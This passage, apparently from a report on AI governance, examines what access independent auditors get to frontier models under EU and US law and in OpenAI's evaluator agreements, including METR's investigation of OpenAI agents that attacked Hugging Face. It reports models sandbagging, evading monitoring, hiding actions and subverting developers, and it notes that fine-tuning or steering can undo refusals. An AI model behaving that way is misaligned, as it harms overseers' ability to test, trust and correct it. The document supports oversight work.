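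Secure hardware runs a computation in a sealed part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read. Tlaie and Farrell thought this was the most promising technical way to protect both sides' inputs, but in 2025 they did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. They thought computing on encrypted data was far from ready for large language models.

### Keeping the auditor's tests private

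When the weights stay on the developer's servers, the auditor's tests usually have to run there too. Bucknall and colleagues call the resulting conflict a mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs to know. Let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner needs to know. The problem arises when

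$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing.$$

Activations are typical of what the evaluator needs and the owner wants to hide. The owner, in turn, wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluator's work, but this reveals the test questions to the owner.

Evaluators have several reasons to hide their tests. If the questions end up in training data, a later model may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. A developer who knows the scoring method can also improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars used signals such as speed and steering position to detect an official emissions test and change how they ran. An AI developer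 would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Evaluators can put only limited trust in a developer's promise not to keep records if they cannot verify it. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one customers will get. This is easier to arrange, because the developer could give each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how it works.

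Keeping tests secret also has drawbacks. Other people can't judge the quality of a test they can't see, and developers may be able to help with a test they understand. Anthropic said after an early audit that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that a developer can help by sharing more about its model without seeing the tests. They accept that evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, because they think independence is worth it.

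The technical remedies are immature. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that would prove a developer was not recording an evaluator's queries, and the early trial of secure hardware still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' information and pass on only what each needs. This would require no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control over the audit and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

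## What access auditors get in law and in practice

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, California or New York entitles independent auditors to a model's activations, gradients or weights, so they get whatever access the developer agrees to give them. The EU comes closest to requiring more. Its code of practice lists white-box access among what evaluators may need, and since August 2026 its regulator has been able to demand access for itself.

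### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but signatories take on its commitments. In its safety and security chapter, Appendix 3.4 covers evaluation teams, who usually work for the developer, and Appendix 3.5 covers independent external evaluators.

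| | In-house teams (Appendix 3.4) | External evaluators (Appendix 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Provide adequate access, information, time and other resources | Have qualified outsiders evaluate the model too, with adequate access and resources |
| What it must provide only "as appropriate" | Activations, gradients, token probabilities, reasoning text, the version with the fewest safeguards | The same list, by reference to Appendix 3.4 |
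| When the duty falls away | No general exception | The model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator |

A developer therefore has to include activations or gradients only if the evaluation calls for them, and the Code does not specify when it does. There is a good argument that evaluations often do. Another appendix requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation, listing fine-tuning as one technique, and to minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. Fine-tuning exposed hidden skill in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game where prompts did not, so a developer that used only prompts would struggle to show that its evaluators had adequate access for that risk.

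External evaluators are in a weaker position, because the developer chooses them and initially judges what they need. The Code also asks developers to give some independent evaluators free access after release so they can keep monitoring the model. For this access, it lists the most capable version, its reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards, but not activations or gradients.

The Code protects external evaluators' tests by barring signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of a test run without the evaluator's permission. Technical guarantees are also starting to appear. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

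The European Commission's own powers are stronger. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or activations, but the wording seems broad enough to cover them. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the power is designed for particular investigations and does not create a routine audit before each release.

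### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved. The act does not require developers to hire an auditor, and it does not specify what an auditor should be able to see. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

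SB 53 can still make a voluntary promise binding, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If a company promised in its framework to let outside evaluators fine-tune its models, it would have to do so until it changed the framework and published its reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its framework for SB 53, also explains how the company follows the EU Code.

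New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the governor signed it in December 2025, amendments brought it close to the California law. Like that law, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and gives outside auditors no right to access a model's internals.

### Access at the developer's discretion

Outside evaluators have mostly worked through an API, which lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, because they have no legal right to more access. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that even the best third-party assessments lacked features standard in more established industries. They proposed four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. The same month, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an organisation to promote such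 audits.

OpenAI has documented its terms in more detail than most. By default, it gives evaluators models intended for release (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). When an evaluation needs more, the company may also provide a version with fewer safeguards, or raw reasoning text. It offers to pay evaluators, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

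Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company says this review is meant to protect confidential information and check facts, but the contract excerpts it has published go further than that purpose requires. They treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work the evaluator produces by using them, so OpenAI can keep an evaluator's findings about an unreleased model private. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on versions that are already public.

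For tests that need the deepest access, outsiders have sometimes reviewed the developer's work instead of running the tests themselves. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to find its worst-case abilities, it gave external assessors the methods and results and adopted some of their recommendations. OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the leading companies have the infrastructure and skill for such experiments. That argument is reasonable for a long reinforcement learning run with web search, but many of the fine-tuning tests that break refusals or restore unlearned knowledge take only minutes of computation.

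Auditors in 2026 typically got somewhat more than plain API access. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how dangerous AI systems might become, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR received raw reasoning text, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and access to both the final model and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. All of the model access was through an API, so the evaluation was grey-box.

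METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the report only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. It also points out that testing a model just before release can't show whether training is merely teaching models to evade monitoring better. An evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems to determine that.

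Governments also depend on developers' goodwill for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with the American and British testing bodies as voluntary. The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the limits of these agreements. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI changed its safeguards to fix a problem, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI relied on its own external red-teaming to confirm the fix. More white-box access would not have solved this, because the institute lacked a proper chance to test the final configuration at all.

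### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its best-documented look inside a company, which came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but spent six there because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

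The seven agreed questions covered matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

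The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text and over a million entries from a message board the agents had set up. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help them read the material, with free access worth about $400,000. They could request more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

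The investigators could not query the main model, an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that had just taken part in an attack was a reasonable precaution, but it left the investigators with less than black-box access to the model that mattered most. They could study what it had done, but could not test what it would do if someone changed the situation, edited its reasoning or steered its activations. Whether the agents would have gone further was out of scope, and the investigators could hardly have answered that question without the model.

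The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR took no payment beyond the free model use, and reports that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text. It also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. METR stands by the findings, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to weigh that risk.

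### From pledges to pilots

The Hugging Face incident strengthened the case for giving evaluators earlier access. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour involved, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

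Leading companies seemed to agree. That month, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". By 22 September, OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

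On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

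| Assessor | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring systems, staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from saved versions, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
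| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

Goodfire is the only assessor whose stated job is to analyse model internals. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It is a different service from checking OpenAI's claims on behalf of the public.

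METR can run saved versions of a model and collect their outputs. This helps it find out when a behaviour appeared, since it can give the same test to early and late versions. Running a model does not by itself let an evaluator read its activations or change its weights. OpenAI also allows METR to conduct "elicitation experiments" within agreed limits, and promises Apollo the tools and computing power for independent tests. These terms could cover fine-tuning or steering, but they don't guarantee it.

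### Who controls publication

The new agreements give evaluators more freedom to publish than the 2025 contracts, mainly because evaluators can describe what OpenAI withheld. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

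Conversations with employees are more restricted. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. The pilot gives Transluce access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish results about such models. The complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff who take part. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the six weeks, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

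Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

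Slack messages and interviews would help an auditor learn which interventions the company has tried, which worked, and whether staff doubt the official results, though they would not help measure how a model responds to steering.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed publicly about what their agreement covered. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six people would spend four months at OpenAI studying training, evaluations and internal use, under "scoped rules of access". Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, then wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

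EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale fear that Apollo may not be able to reach a definite conclusion.

OpenAI's November description of Apollo's first stage mentions released and unreleased models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, which is clearly wider than one part of one model's training. If Meinke describes OpenAI's position correctly, the company has narrowed what it announced, but OpenAI says he does not. The announcement also uses words such as "selected" and "relevant", which leave much of the scope open to dispute.

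With a narrow scope, Apollo could still examine whether one stage of training rewarded subversion. But it could not show that models never attempted subversion in internal use, because that claim covers everywhere the company runs them.

### The terms compared with the tests

The next table compares access that OpenAI has granted or described with what the main tests of safety training require.

| Test | Access needed | Closest arrangement at OpenAI |
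|---|---|---|
| Compare a model with and without its safeguards | A version with minimal safeguards | METR's "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Count how often a model writes that it suspects a test | Raw reasoning text | METR in June, Transluce in its pilot |
| Find suspicion that the model never writes down | Activations | Goodfire's analysis of internals |
| Check whether refusals or forgotten knowledge survive retraining | Fine-tuning, without filters on the training examples | None in the terms METR listed in June or Transluce lists for its pilot |
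| Remove a refusal direction or steer, with random vectors as controls | Reading and changing activations | Possibly Goodfire, if its analysis includes interventions |

Evaluators who report to the public can therefore run tests that only require prompting a model and reading its text. They can measure how the model behaves and, with a less guarded version, estimate how much its refusals conceal. They are much less likely to be able to find out how little retraining would undo those refusals, or whether a small change to the activations at one layer would. The public still depends largely on what developers measure and choose to publish for these results.

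The restriction on internal models could also apply if Transluce compared a released model with a less guarded copy that OpenAI keeps for its own use. If that copy counts as an internal-only model, Transluce could calculate the gap but not publish it.

OpenAI's interpretability and safety researchers can presumably steer and fine-tune its models, so Altman's original promise would cover most of these tests if OpenAI gave evaluators the same tools as employees who do similar work. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.
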